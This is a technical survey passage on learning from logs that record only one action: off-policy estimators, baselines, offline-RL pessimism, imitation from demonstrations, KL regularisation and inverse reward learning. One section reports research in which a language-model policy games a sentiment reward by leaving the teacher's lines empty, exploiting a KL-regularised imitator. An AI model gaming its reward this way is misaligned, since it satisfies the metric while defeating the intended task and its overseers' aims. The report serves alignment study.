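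When zero lies inside the scale, the formula overstates the worst possible loss. Suppose rewards run from −0.5 to 0.5 and the log contains only A. Scoring B as zero places it at the midpoint of the scale, which is the minimax-regret rule for a learner that cannot mix actions. The worst possible loss is 0.5, half of what the formula gives. The zero default is therefore safest when the scale is centred on zero, for someone who knows the scale's true limits and cares about regret.

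### Estimators that are unaffected by a shift

If adding a constant to the rewards and rerunning the analysis changes the learned policy, the method is relying on an assumed reward for B. A method can pass this test and still have no evidence about B.

Swaminathan and Joachims, in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*, designed an estimator to pass this test. They noticed that IPS goes wrong in small samples even when the logging policy has some chance of taking each action. Their example has $k$ inputs and $k$ outputs, and the logging policy picks outputs at random. The learner tries to minimise a loss that is −2 when the output matches the input and −1 otherwise. If each input appears at most once in the log, a policy that copies the logged outputs has an estimated loss of $-k$ or lower, though no policy has a true loss below −2. Adding 2 to every loss reverses the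 error, so that a policy that avoids every logged output has an estimated loss of zero, the same as the best policy.

The self-normalised estimator replaces the division by $n$ with a division by the total weight:

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{SN}}(\pi)=\frac{\sum_i w_i r_i}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad w_i=\frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_0(a_i\mid x_i)}.$$

Adding a constant to every reward now adds the same constant to every estimate. Swaminathan and Joachims prove that the estimate approaches the true value as the log grows, if the logging policy gives every action a nonzero probability.

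When the log contains only A, the formula gives A's average reward over the requests where the new policy takes A. The estimate is 0.56 for "always A", 0.80 for "A in kind 1, B in kind 2", and 0.20 for the reverse. For "always B" it is undefined, because the formula divides zero by zero. The policy that takes A only where A does best, and B everywhere else, gets the highest estimate. This happens to be the right policy here. But if there were ten kinds of request, with A's average reward ranging from 0.90 to 0.99, the policy with the highest estimate would still take B in nine of them, whatever reward B earned.

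Later work connects self-normalisation to the choice of a zero point. *Optimal Baseline Corrections for Off-Policy Contextual Bandits* (2024) explains that, for learning a policy, self-normalisation is equivalent to subtracting a suitable constant, called a baseline, from the rewards. For evaluating a policy, *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation* (2026) finds that the best such baseline gives more accurate estimates than self-normalisation in large samples. Both results concern the efficient use of recorded rewards, and neither supplies a reward for an action that has no recorded rewards.

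### Baselines in language model training

Developers face the same choice when they train a language model on answers that another model, or an older copy of the same model, has written. Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, study a simple rule that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\bigl[(r(y)-V)\log\pi(y)\bigr],$$

where $y$ is an answer and $V$ is the baseline. The rule makes answers with rewards above $V$ more likely and answers with rewards below it less likely. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, setting $V=0$ means imitating the right answers and ignoring the wrong ones. Setting $V=1$ means learning only from mistakes.

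When a model trains on its own fresh answers, the baseline affects only how noisy the training is, but when the answers are older or come from another source, it changes the resulting model. Arnal and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model with a separate parameter for each answer, a baseline below the average logged reward leads to a policy at least as good as the one that produced the logged answers. With a baseline at or above that average, the policy typically collapses onto a single answer.

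They then trained Llama 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems. The answers used for training came from a copy of the model that they updated every 250 steps. All seven runs with the baseline set to each problem's average reward collapsed. Seven runs with the baseline 0.1 lower were more stable.

Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, explain why a lower baseline helps. For a version of the rule that also penalises drifting from a reference model, they show that lowering the baseline is equivalent to adding a term that imitates the logged answers, which acts as pessimism about answers the log doesn't contain. With the lower baseline, they guarantee that the learned policy does nearly as well as any policy the log covers, whereas their guarantee without it requires the log to cover every policy the learner might consider.

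For a log of A alone, the only policy covered is "always A", so the guarantee is little more than that the learned policy will match the current system. The training rule raises A's probability wherever A's average reward exceeds $V$ and lowers it wherever the average is below $V$, so $V$ acts as B's assumed reward. If $V$ equals A's average reward in each context, the increases and decreases cancel, and the policy learns nothing from the log. If $V$ is slightly lower, the policy becomes "always A".

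### When a regression model fills in B

Direct modelling does not explicitly score B as zero, because it uses the fitted regression model's prediction for B. But when the log contains only A, that prediction depends on how the programmer represented the actions. Suppose the model is linear, every coefficient starts at zero, and training uses gradient descent, which adjusts the coefficients in small steps to reduce the error.

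| How the model represents the action | Prediction for B in kind 1 | Prediction for B in kind 2 | Argmax policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate coefficients for A and B | 0 | 0 | Always A |
| Shared coefficients, plus an adjustment for B | 0.8 | 0.2 | Tie everywhere |
| Shared coefficients, plus an adjustment for A | 0.4 | −0.2 | Always A |

All three models predict A's averages perfectly. In the last row, the shared constant and A's adjustment must add up to 0.8. They receive identical updates during training, so each ends at 0.4. B's prediction includes only the shared constant, so it is 0.4. A neural network with a separate output for B usually initializes that output randomly, so its prediction for B is partly random.

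Strehl, Langford and Kakade (2010) identified this weakness in an advertising problem in *Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data*. They imagine a log in which one action appears a million times and another a hundred times. A model that has to trade off accuracy between them will fit the common action well and the rare one poorly. The argmax treats the two predictions as equally reliable, so it may choose the rare action because of an error in its predicted reward. The problem is worse for actions that never appear, and when there are many of them, the highest score is also likely to belong to one whose reward the model has overestimated.

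Their data came from an advertising company with about 880,000 ads. They trained a model on 35 million page visits to predict clicks, then tested two ways of using such a model. The naive policy chose the ad with the highest prediction among all ads. The alternative considered only ads that had appeared on the page in question, and its training gave extra weight to rarely shown ads. The alternative scored 0.0132, and a random choice among the ads shown on that page scored 0.0111. The naive policy scored 0 and never chose an ad that a user had clicked, in a test sample with 8,373 clicks.

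That zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test used a form of IPS, which would have given zero to any policy that picks unlogged ads, even one that had found excellent ads nobody had tried. Strehl and colleagues considered whether this explained the naive policy's score, but rejected the idea because the ads it chose were implausible. Their case against the naive policy depends more on that check than on the score.

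They also prove that, apart from errors in the estimated propensities, their estimator can underestimate a policy's value on average but not overestimate it. The proof relies on rewards lying between 0 and 1. If rewards ran from −1 to 0, scoring missing actions as zero would make untested policies look better than they are.

Better models have not removed the difficulty. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) still warns of large extrapolation errors when data on individual actions are sparse. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that large networks predicting rewards did better than networks trained directly as policies, but their guarantee requires every action to have at least some minimum probability in every context. As that minimum approaches zero, their upper bound on the loss goes to infinity.

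### Restricting actions, extrapolating rewards and restricting policies

Sachdeva and colleagues tested three remedies for logs that lack some actions in some contexts. They used CIFAR-10 and credit-card records in which they treated 20 features as the context and another 8 as the rewards of 8 actions.

The most direct remedy is to forbid any action that the logging policy never takes in the current context. This removes the bias, but it did poorly in the experiments, and the researchers suspect that it often removed the best action. It is also slow, because the system must recompute the logging policy's probabilities for every new request. When the log contains only A, this remedy forbids B, so the resulting policy always takes A.

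Another approach is to keep every action and estimate a reward for the missing ones. The bias is the average error of those estimates, weighted by how often the policy relies on them. Filling in the lowest possible reward gives a cautious policy that does not depend on the zero point. Filling in a regression model's predictions usually worked better in the experiments, but when the researchers gave the model fewer input features, the policies that relied on it became much worse.

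Doubly robust estimation, which combines a reward model with IPS, was among the best methods on both data sets. It uses the recorded rewards to correct the model's errors. For a log of A alone, its estimate simplifies to

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[\pi(A\mid x_i)\,r_i+\pi(B\mid x_i)\,\hat\mu(B,x_i)\bigr].$$

The correction replaces the model's prediction for A with the recorded reward but doesn't change its prediction for B. Tamano notes that, in general, the bias of this estimator depends on the model's errors for the missing actions.

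Sachdeva and colleagues recommend limiting how often the policy may take unlogged actions. The learner chooses a maximum share $\kappa$ and considers only policies whose support divergence is at most $\kappa$. This method did well on both data sets, including with the shifted rewards, and needed no reward model.

In the running example, the limit controls how many requests B gets, and A's rewards determine which ones. On the original scale, the zero default never chooses B, so the limit has no effect. If 1 is subtracted from every reward, the default would send every request to B, but a 40% limit restricts B to kind 2, where A does worst, which gives the 0.68 policy. The limit would produce the same policy even if B were useless, though it would also cap the loss in reward.

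Sachdeva and colleagues show that such a limit is equivalent to shifting the rewards by some constant. In the running example, a 40% limit is equivalent to subtracting any constant between 0.2 and 0.8. Choosing $\kappa$ is therefore another way of choosing B's assumed reward, but a manager may find it easier to decide how many requests to risk on an untested action than to guess its reward.

If the application doesn't suggest a limit, a method called MinSup can set one. It estimates the reward of missing actions from the logged actions that the system took least often, on the assumption that rarely chosen actions resemble those it never chose. On CIFAR-10, with 81% of actions missing, accuracy was 85.2% with a limit chosen with full knowledge of the rewards, 84.7% with MinSup's limit, and 83.5% when assuming the worst possible reward for missing actions.

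When the log contains only A, the least common logged action is A itself, so MinSup scores B at A's overall average.

| Remedy applied to a log of A alone | Score given to B (original scale) | Policy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbid missing actions | None | Always A | 0.56 |
| Fill in the lowest reward | 0 | Always A | 0.56 |
| Fill in a model's prediction | Depends on the model | Could be any | 0.38 to 0.68 |
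| Subtract 1, limit B to 40% of requests | 1, up to the limit | A in kind 1, B in kind 2 | 0.68 |
| Fill in MinSup's estimate | 0.56 | A in kind 1, B in kind 2 | 0.68 |

The last two rows do well only because B's true average lies between A's two averages. The experiments offer little support for using these remedies on a log with only one action, because each of their logs contained several. When a label was missing for one image, a reward model could learn about it from similar images where it appeared, and MinSup could use some rarely chosen actions. Tanaka and colleagues treat fully deterministic logging as a harder problem for this reason, and report that existing estimators fail badly on it.

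### When zero is the right score

Scoring B as zero is correct when B is known to earn exactly zero in every context, on the same scale as A's rewards. For example, when an advertiser decides whether to bid for an ad slot and the reward is the profit from the slot, not bidding earns nothing. The advertiser should therefore bid wherever the expected profit is positive, as the argmax policy does.

If B has a known value other than zero, like the lender's refusal, the learner should subtract that value from every reward. B's true reward is then zero, so scoring it as zero is correct and the argmax policy is the best one. If that value varies between contexts, the learner has to subtract a different amount in each. Economists also fix one option's reward as a reference point, but that convention doesn't reveal how much the option is worth.

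Taking no action can still earn a reward. If a hospital scores 1 for each patient who recovers, an untreated patient's expected score is the chance of recovering without treatment, which may be high. Scoring no treatment as zero credits the treatment with every recovery, including those that would have happened anyway. The hospital would then treat everyone with any chance of recovery, even patients whom the treatment makes worse.

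## Training cautiously when rewards are zero or wrong

Scoring B as zero is cautious only if zero is the lowest possible reward. Researchers in offline reinforcement learning use a more deliberate form of caution called pessimism, in which the learner scores every action near the worst value the data allow. An action with no records therefore gets the lowest possible score, whether or not that is zero. Policies trained this way sometimes work well even after someone has replaced all the recorded rewards with zeros or wrong numbers. Pessimism might also help a learner with no rewards for B, but that depends on why these policies work well.

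### Pessimism in a two-hour example

A machine runs for two hours. At the start of each hour, a controller chooses setting A or B, and each hour earns a reward between 0 and 1. In the log, the controller always chose A. The machine starts cool, and A earns 0.6 on average when the machine is cool. An hour of A leaves it warm, and A earns 0.3 when it is warm.

A pessimistic learner works backwards from the last hour:

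1. In the second hour, A's average is 0.3. The learner subtracts an allowance for sampling error, say 0.05, and scores A at 0.25. B has no records, so it gets the lowest reward an hour can bring, which is 0.
2. In the first hour, A earns 0.6 and leads to a state worth 0.25. After another 0.05 for sampling error, its score is 0.80. B might earn nothing and lead to a state where nothing can be earned, so it gets the lowest total for two hours, again 0.
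3. The learner takes the action with the highest score in each hour, which is A both times.

Subtracting 1 from every reward doesn't change this policy, because it lowers both first-hour scores by 2.

A low score for a state also lowers the scores of actions that lead to it, even if the log contains those actions. Suppose that A overheats the machine in 60% of runs and the operators stop those runs, so the log has no second-hour records for an overheated machine. The log also contains a third setting, C, which earns only 0.5 in the first hour but always leaves the machine warm. Because the overheated state has no records, the learner scores it at 0, which lowers A's score to 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.65. C scores 0.5 + 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.70, so the learner prefers C.

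*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) lists several ways to build in this caution. A programmer can keep the new policy close to the logging policy, penalise rarely seen actions, exclude those actions, or train the policy against an opponent that looks for the least favourable values consistent with the data.

### Good policies from wrong rewards

If every recorded reward in the machine example is set to 0 and the lowest possible reward is −1 an hour, C scores −0.10, A scores −0.67 and B scores −2. The learner still picks C, although the log no longer shows how well any setting performs. C is a good choice if overheating is bad, but the learner found it only because the operators stopped the runs that overheated. The result also depends on the lowest possible reward being below the recorded rewards. If it were 0, B would score 0 and the learner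 would pick B.

Li and colleagues found the same effect on standard benchmarks. They trained about 16,000 policies with five algorithms. ATAC and PSPI are provably pessimistic, IQL and CQL are popular with practitioners, and the Decision Transformer predicts actions from past behaviour and has no explicit pessimism. Besides the true rewards, they tried three wrong versions: zero everywhere, a random number between 0 and 1 for each step, and the true reward with its sign reversed. Their baseline was behaviour cloning, which ignores rewards and learns to predict the logged action in each state.

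One group of tasks came from D4RL, a collection of data sets for simulated robots that have to run forward. On its scale, a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. The table gives the scores for ATAC.

| Data set | Behaviour cloning | True rewards | Zero rewards | Random rewards | Negated rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
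| Walker2d, medium | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Halfcheetah, medium | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| Halfcheetah, medium-expert | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

The hopper is a one-legged robot, and an episode (one run of the task) ends early if it falls. On the medium data, policies trained with any of the three wrong rewards outperformed those trained with the true rewards and kept the hopper upright for almost the full 1,000 steps, compared with 541 for behaviour cloning. The halfcheetah's episodes always last 1,000 steps. With the wrong rewards, its policies did no better than imitation on the medium data and much worse on the medium-expert data. The rewards mattered more on the medium-replay data because those data come from many different policies and offer many ways to stay within the data, some of them poor.

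The algorithm also mattered. On the walker2d medium data, CQL scored 81.4 with the true rewards but 2.0 with zero rewards and 1.2 with random ones, both far below behaviour cloning.

In a second group of tasks, a simulated robot arm did things like insert a peg or open a door. ATAC inserted the peg in 82% of trials with the true rewards, 88% with zero rewards, 83% with random rewards and 92% with negated rewards. Behaviour cloning succeeded in 58%. But on a bin-picking task, behaviour cloning succeeded 72% of the time, and ATAC succeeded less than half the time whichever rewards it used.

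In all these experiments, the researchers used the true rewards to choose the degree of pessimism for every algorithm except the Decision Transformer. They ran trained policies in the simulator and kept the setting that scored best on the real task. Someone with only a log of wrong rewards could not do this, so the results show what a well-chosen degree of pessimism can achieve.

### Why staying within the data can be enough

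The explanation that Li and colleagues give has two parts. First, they prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves a constrained problem, even if nobody programmed the constraint:

$$\max_\pi V_{\tilde r}(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_c(\pi)\le 0.$$

Here $\tilde r$ is the reward in the data, which may be wrong, and $V_{\tilde r}(\pi)$ is the policy's expected total reward under $\tilde r$, with later rewards counting for less. The cost $c(s,a)$ is 1 if action $a$ never appears in state $s$ in the data, and 0 otherwise. Since the cost is never negative, the constraint means that the policy must never take an action in a state where the data doesn't include it. The researchers call this tendency to stay within the data a survival instinct.

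They prove this by showing that a pessimistic algorithm does nearly as well as possible for every reward function that matches the recorded rewards and stays above a low floor elsewhere. One of those functions heavily penalizes leaving the data, so the learned policy must do well under that one too.

The second part is about who collected the data and how. Li and colleagues call data positively biased when, for every wrong reward under consideration, any policy that solves the constrained problem is also nearly optimal under the true reward. They prove that if the data have this bias and cover everything the best policy does, a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm can use any of those wrong rewards to learn a near-optimal policy that rarely goes outside what the data cover.

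Their example is a grid with a key worth +1 and lava worth −1. The collectors stopped every run that touched the lava and let the others continue until time ran out. A run that reached the key could stay there indefinitely, so longer runs ended closer to the key. The pessimistic learner favours long runs because it gives the lowest value to whatever would have followed an early stop. It learned the same successful policy from all three wrong rewards. Behaviour cloning failed because it copied moves from every run, including the stopped ones.

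Positive bias can come from small decisions about how data are recorded. In the robot-arm tasks, the researchers ended each successful episode and marked it as finished, which the algorithm treats as staying at the goal forever. In the original software, successes and failures both last 500 steps, and the researchers note that such data generally have no positive bias. For the hopper and walker2d, they removed the final steps in which the robot fell, so that lying on the ground would not count as a state within the data.

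This mechanism makes it possible to train on one-sided data deliberately. Li and colleagues deleted every step that incurred a safety cost from 16 data sets for simulated vehicles, then trained ATAC on the rest. ATAC stayed within the cost limit on nine tasks, including one where its cost equalled the limit. The best specialised safety method for each task, which could learn from the unsafe steps, did so on seven. On the four tasks that involved circling, ATAC's cost was roughly three to six times the limit. Li and colleagues suggest that such training could help where collecting bad examples would be unethical, for instance because it would harm patients.

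### Testing what the rewards contributed

To separate the effect of the rewards from the effect of the data, Li and colleagues propose retraining on the three wrong rewards and measuring how well the resulting policies do on the real task. If $J^*$ is the best achievable return and the other $J$s are the returns from the wrong rewards, their estimate of positive bias is

$$\frac{J^*}{\max\{J^*-\min(J_{\text{zero}},J_{\text{random}},J_{\text{negated}}),\,0\}}.$$

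With 100 as the best score, the figure is 100/(100 − 91.5), or about 12, for the hopper medium data and 100/(100 − 41.0), or about 1.7, for the halfcheetah medium-expert data. When the figure is high, a good policy is weak evidence that the algorithm learned anything from the rewards. The test requires a simulator or a live trial to measure the true returns.

When a log contains only A, "always A" is the only policy that stays within the data, so we can predict without an experiment that a pessimistic learner will return it whether the rewards are right, zero, random or negated. The theorem doesn't help, because it assumes that the data cover the best policy, which for this log means assuming that A is already the best action. If it is, the learner returns the best policy without having learned anything about B's reward.

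The bias in the data can also favour behaviour the user doesn't want. Li and colleagues warn that a pessimistic learner may then behave badly even with the right rewards. For example, if a company's records reflect discrimination, relabelling them with a fairer reward may not correct the policy, because the policy stays close to the behaviour in the records. Broader data would loosen that constraint but would also make the learner depend more on good rewards.

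### Zero rewards for unlabelled steps

A learner often has a small log with rewards and a much larger one without. In *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) gave every unlabelled step the lowest possible reward, which they set to zero, and trained a pessimistic algorithm on both logs. These zero rewards are often wrong, but the extra steps still show how actions change the state.

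If a share $f(s,a)$ of the records for an action in a state have labels and the rest count as zero, the average reward in the data is $f(s,a)\,r(s,a)$. When one record in ten has a label everywhere, true averages of 0.8 and 0.4 become 0.08 and 0.04. Every reward shrinks by the same factor, so the best policy remains the best. If the share varies, a worse action can appear better. For example, if half the records of the second action have labels, its average becomes 0.20, which is higher than the first action's 0.08.

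Yu and colleagues prove a lower bound on the learned policy's performance that captures the trade-off between this reward bias and sampling error. Sampling error falls with extra data and rises as the learned policy moves away from the data (distribution shift). In the bound, sampling error grows with the square of the task's length, while reward bias grows only in proportion to the length. Giving unlabelled data zero reward is therefore most attractive for long tasks with few labels and plenty of unlabelled data.

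They also derive how to reweight the data. To reduce reward bias alone, the share of each state and action should be proportional to

$$\sqrt{d_L(s,a)\,d^\pi(s,a)},$$

where $d_L$ is how often the pair appears in the labelled data and $d^\pi$ is how often the learned policy would visit it. In practice they used a simpler rule, keeping an unlabelled step only if its cautious value estimate was high compared with those of the labelled steps.

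Their hopper experiments combined 10,000 labelled steps with about a million unlabelled ones.

| Labelled data | Unlabelled data | Labelled only | Zero labels | Zero labels, reweighted | True rewards throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Random | 77.1 | 78.8 | 82.1 | 86.1 |
| Expert | Medium | 77.1 | 64.8 | 78.1 | 64.6 |
| Medium | Random | 28.7 | 9.9 | 33.2 | 38.9 |
| Medium | Expert | 28.7 | 106.7 | 108.9 | 107.5 |
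| Random | Medium | 9.6 | 47.1 | 63.5 | 69.8 |

In two rows, labelling the extra data with zeros gave a lower score than using no extra data, for different reasons. When the labelled data were expert and the rest medium, even the true rewards gave only 64.6, so the wrong labels did not cause the drop. When the labelled data were medium and the rest random, the true rewards raised the score to 38.9, while zeros lowered it to 9.9. Reweighting fixed the problem in both cases.

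On four robot tasks with doors and drawers, the average success rate rose from 33% with labelled data alone to 56% with zero labels and 71% with reweighting. Filling in rewards from a learned model gave 41%. Yu and colleagues suggest that a policy comes to favour steps whose rewards the model overestimates, whereas zero labels are never too high. Zero labels and reweighting helped even though around 60% of the unlabelled data had succeeded at the task.

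For an action that appears only in the unlabelled data, $f$ is 0, so its immediate reward again defaults to zero. The action can still score well if the records show that it leads to states where later rewards are higher. Suppose A earns 0.2 on an unstable patient, who stays unstable, and 0.8 on a stable one. If unlabelled records show that B always stabilises the patient, then B followed by A scores at least 0 + 0.8, while A followed by A scores 0.4. This is evidence for B, provided rewards can't be negative.

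Later work replaces the zero reward with a cautious estimate. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data Sharing through Kernel Function Approximation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lai, Chang and Wu, 2024) extends a method that predicts rewards from the labelled data and subtracts a penalty where the prediction is uncertain. One part of its bound on the loss shrinks as the labelled log grows and the other shrinks as the unlabelled log grows, so no amount of unlabelled data makes up for having too few labels. The bound also requires data that cover every policy under consideration.

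### Paying only for demonstrated steps

Constant rewards can also turn demonstrations into a training signal. *SQIL* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2019) assigns a reward of 1 to every step an expert demonstrated and 0 to every step the learner takes itself. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains on batches with equal numbers of expert and learner steps, without estimating the expert's reward.

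The learner has an incentive to return to situations like those in the demonstrations. Behaviour cloning provides no such incentive, so small mistakes can lead the learner into states where it has no demonstration to copy. Reddy and colleagues show that their method closely resembles behaviour cloning with an added penalty that favours explanations in which few steps earn any reward.

In a car-racing game, both methods did about as well as the expert from the usual start, with SQIL scoring 704 and behaviour cloning 698. The researchers then began each race with the car turned sideways, which never happened in the demonstrations. From that position, SQIL scored 375, behaviour cloning −45 and the expert 480.

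SQIL relies on data from its own trials. In a lunar-landing game with an unfamiliar starting position, SQIL landed successfully 89% of the time and behaviour cloning 7%. When the researchers removed the steps SQIL collected in its own trials, its success rate fell to 12%. Those trials provide records of other actions and their consequences, which someone with a fixed log of A doesn't have.

The zeros also become less accurate as the learner improves, because more of its own steps resemble the expert's but still earn 0. Drawing half of each batch from the demonstrations keeps the average reward for expert-like steps at one half or more. The researchers also recommend stopping once the training error levels off.

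### When the sign of a constant reward matters

In the one-step problems of the previous section, adding a constant to every reward left the best policy unchanged. It can change the best policy when the agent's actions affect how long an episode lasts. Ignoring discounting, a constant reward of $c$ per step adds $cT$ to the total reward of an episode of $T$ steps. A positive constant therefore favors longer episodes, and a negative constant favors shorter ones.

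Suppose a spacecraft earns a reward of 1 for landing and 0 otherwise, and it can either land at step 50 or hover until step 1,000 without landing. If an engineer adds 0.01 to the reward at every step, landing earns 1.5 and hovering earns 10. Subtracting 0.01 instead gives 0.5 for landing and −10 for hovering, but a quick crash would also score higher than a slow landing if crashing carried no separate penalty.

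Reddy and colleagues describe this problem in an adversarial imitation method they used for comparison. Its learned reward was always positive, while the end of an episode counted as zero, so the method encouraged policies to avoid ending episodes. That happened to suit Breakout and Space Invaders, where the player needs to stay alive. SQIL also assumes zero at the end of a demonstration, but it worked both in games where ending is bad and in games where success means ending. The researchers take this as a sign that SQIL is not very sensitive to that assumption.

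### When the policy to stay close to is itself a guess

Pessimism keeps a policy near the data. Developers of language models often use a related safeguard, training a model for high reward while penalising it for departing from a base model that imitates human text. The usual measure of departure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for one decision is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\beta)=\sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)},$$

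where $\pi$ is the new policy and $\beta$ the base policy. If $\beta$ never takes B, any policy that sometimes does has an infinite penalty.

*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) points out that an imitator has seen only a finite record of its demonstrator, so in a new situation it can't assign zero probability to actions the demonstrator would never take. A policy trained for reward can then exploit the probability that remains.

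A policy can switch to an action that never appears in the data and still have a small KL divergence from the imitator. Suppose an imitator is trained on records of a system that always takes A, and assigns a probability of 1/1,000 to the system switching permanently to B after some event that hasn't happened yet. Every record so far fits "always A" and "A until the event" equally well, so more records of the same kind don't change the odds between them. Once the event occurs, a policy that takes B forever has a total KL divergence of at most log 1,000, or about 6.9 nats, however long it runs, because the switch adds to the divergence only once and the imitator then predicts B.

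Cohen and colleagues prove a general version for an idealised imitator that gives some weight to every computable explanation of its data and more weight to simpler ones. After an unprecedented event, some policy earns nearly the maximum reward with a KL divergence from the imitator that depends mainly on the length of the shortest program that describes the reward and the event. The bound doesn't depend directly on the amount of training data, so more data help only by making simple unprecedented events rarer, which happens extremely slowly.

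They looked for the effect in Mixtral, an open-weight language model. The trained policy wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, the unmodified model wrote the student's, and the reward was how positive the student's replies sounded. When the policy could diverge from the unmodified model by 20 nats over a whole conversation, it learned to leave the teacher's lines empty. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and reliably received a reward of 0.5. Most of the divergence came early, as the policy established the silence, and continuing it added little. With a limit of 10 nats, the policy did the same less reliably.

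A budget of 10 nats corresponds to behaviour with a probability of about 1 in 22,000, and the researchers doubt that teachers keep answering with silence in even that share of real conversations. GPT-3.5 judged the original model's transcripts better than those of the 20-nat policies 89% of the time. The experiment used one reward and a handful of training runs, and silence is annoying rather than catastrophic, but it does show a policy turning an imitator's remaining uncertainty into its main behaviour.

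Cohen and colleagues propose making the imitator pessimistic as well. It keeps a set of plausible explanations of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. With high probability the true explanation is in the set, so an action that the demonstrator would never take gets probability zero. The probabilities may then add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks a person for help with the remaining probability. In the example above, if both explanations are in the set when the event occurs, one gives B probability zero and the other gives A probability zero, so the imitator always asks. An exact version is impossible to compute, and the researchers leave open how to approximate it.

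## Inferring reward from the choice when no rewards are recorded

A pessimistic learner keeps to A because the log contains no other action. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) and discrete choice models also favour A, but on the assumption that whoever chose A did so because it was better. This assumption lets the learner do without the reward column.

The policy "always A" follows directly from the assumption, but how much better A is is harder to infer. A learner needs that number to decide whether A is worth its drawbacks, or to predict what the same chooser would want in new circumstances.

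### If the chooser never makes mistakes

Suppose the chooser always takes the action with the highest mean reward. For every context $x$ in the log, we then know that

$$\mu(A,x)\ \ge\ \mu(B,x),$$

and nothing more. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, A's advantage could be anything from 0 to 1. More rows don't narrow this range, because each new row in the same context repeats the same inequality.

A constant reward also satisfies the inequality. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that it explains any behaviour, because every action is optimal when all rewards are equal. Giving the chosen action any positive reward and every other action zero also always works. So the same log is compatible with a chooser who was indifferent between the actions and with one who strongly preferred the chosen action.

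### The feasible reward set

Some researchers describe every reward that would make the observed behaviour optimal, instead of picking one. These rewards form the feasible reward set. In the running example, the set contains every pair of rewards in which A earns at least as much as B.

The set is harder to work out when actions change later states. An early definition, from 2021, required the expert's action to be the best one in every state, including states the expert never visits. No log of the expert's behaviour can settle that. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, require only that the expert's policy earns the highest possible total from the starting state. Writing $J(\pi;r,p)$ for the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ under reward $r$, when $p$ gives the probabilities of the next state, their set is

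$$\mathcal R_p=\bigl\{\,r:\ J(\pi_E;r,p)=\max_\pi J(\pi;r,p)\,\bigr\},$$

where $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy. What the expert would do in unvisited states no longer matters.

The set still depends on where the untried actions lead, which the log doesn't show. Lazzati and colleagues therefore replace it with two sets that a learner can work out. Let $p'$ range over all the transition models that agree with the log. A reward is surely feasible if it makes the expert optimal under every such $p'$, and possibly feasible if it does so under at least one:

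$$\bigcap_{p'}\mathcal R_{p'}\ \subseteq\ \mathcal R_p\ \subseteq\ \bigcup_{p'}\mathcal R_{p'}.$$

They prove that no learner can bracket the true set more tightly with the same data.

For example, a workshop can service a machine in the first hour (A) or run it straight away (B). Servicing earns 0 and leaves a working machine, which earns 1 in the second hour. Running it in the first hour earns 0.4. If that breaks the machine, B earns 0.4 in total and the expert was right to choose A. If the machine survives, it earns another 1 in the second hour, so B earns 1.4 in total and the expert was wrong. These rewards are possibly feasible, but we cannot establish that they are surely feasible from a log that contains only A, because it has no record of whether B breaks the machine.

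The example is an instance of a general result that Lazzati and colleagues call "a bitter lesson". If the data come only from an expert who never varies, every surely feasible reward gives the expert's action at least as high an immediate reward as any alternative. This is because the data don't rule out that B leads exactly where A leads. Future rewards would then be equal, and A could be optimal only if its immediate reward were at least as high as B's. The learner can therefore never be sure that the expert gave up immediate reward for a larger reward later, although such trade-offs are a main reason to infer rewards instead of copying actions.

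Records of which states follow B can remove this restriction, even if they contain no rewards. Once the learner knows that B's next states differ from A's, some surely feasible rewards give B a higher immediate reward than A. In the workshop, a few records of unserviced machines breaking would be enough to make the true rewards surely feasible.

### Grading explanations

The feasible set treats a reward that narrowly fails to explain the expert's behaviour the same as one that fails completely. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, propose a graded measure instead. It is the amount by which the expert falls short of the best policy under the candidate reward:

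$$\max_\pi J(\pi;r,p)-J(\pi_E;r,p).$$

A score of zero means the reward is feasible, and higher scores mean a worse fit. The paper's example is a person who eats a muffin when cake and soup are also available. A reward of 0.99 for the muffin, 1 for the cake and 0 for the soup scores 0.01. Lowering the muffin's reward to 0 raises the score to 1. Swapping the rewards of cake and soup changes neither score, because we can't infer from the choice of a muffin which of the other two the person prefers.

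Under the strict definition, a single choice can also greatly change the set of feasible rewards. Lazzati and colleagues consider a problem in which A earns the same reward $\theta$ in every state and B always earns 0. If the expert always takes A, $\theta$ can be anything from 0 to 1. If the expert takes B in just one state, $\theta$ must be exactly 0, because both actions are optimal only if they earn the same reward. A method for learning the feasible set therefore has to see the expert's choice in every state, which is impossible when there are millions of states. If the expert takes B in one of 1,000 equally common states, $\theta=1$ gets a score of only 0.001 under the graded measure.

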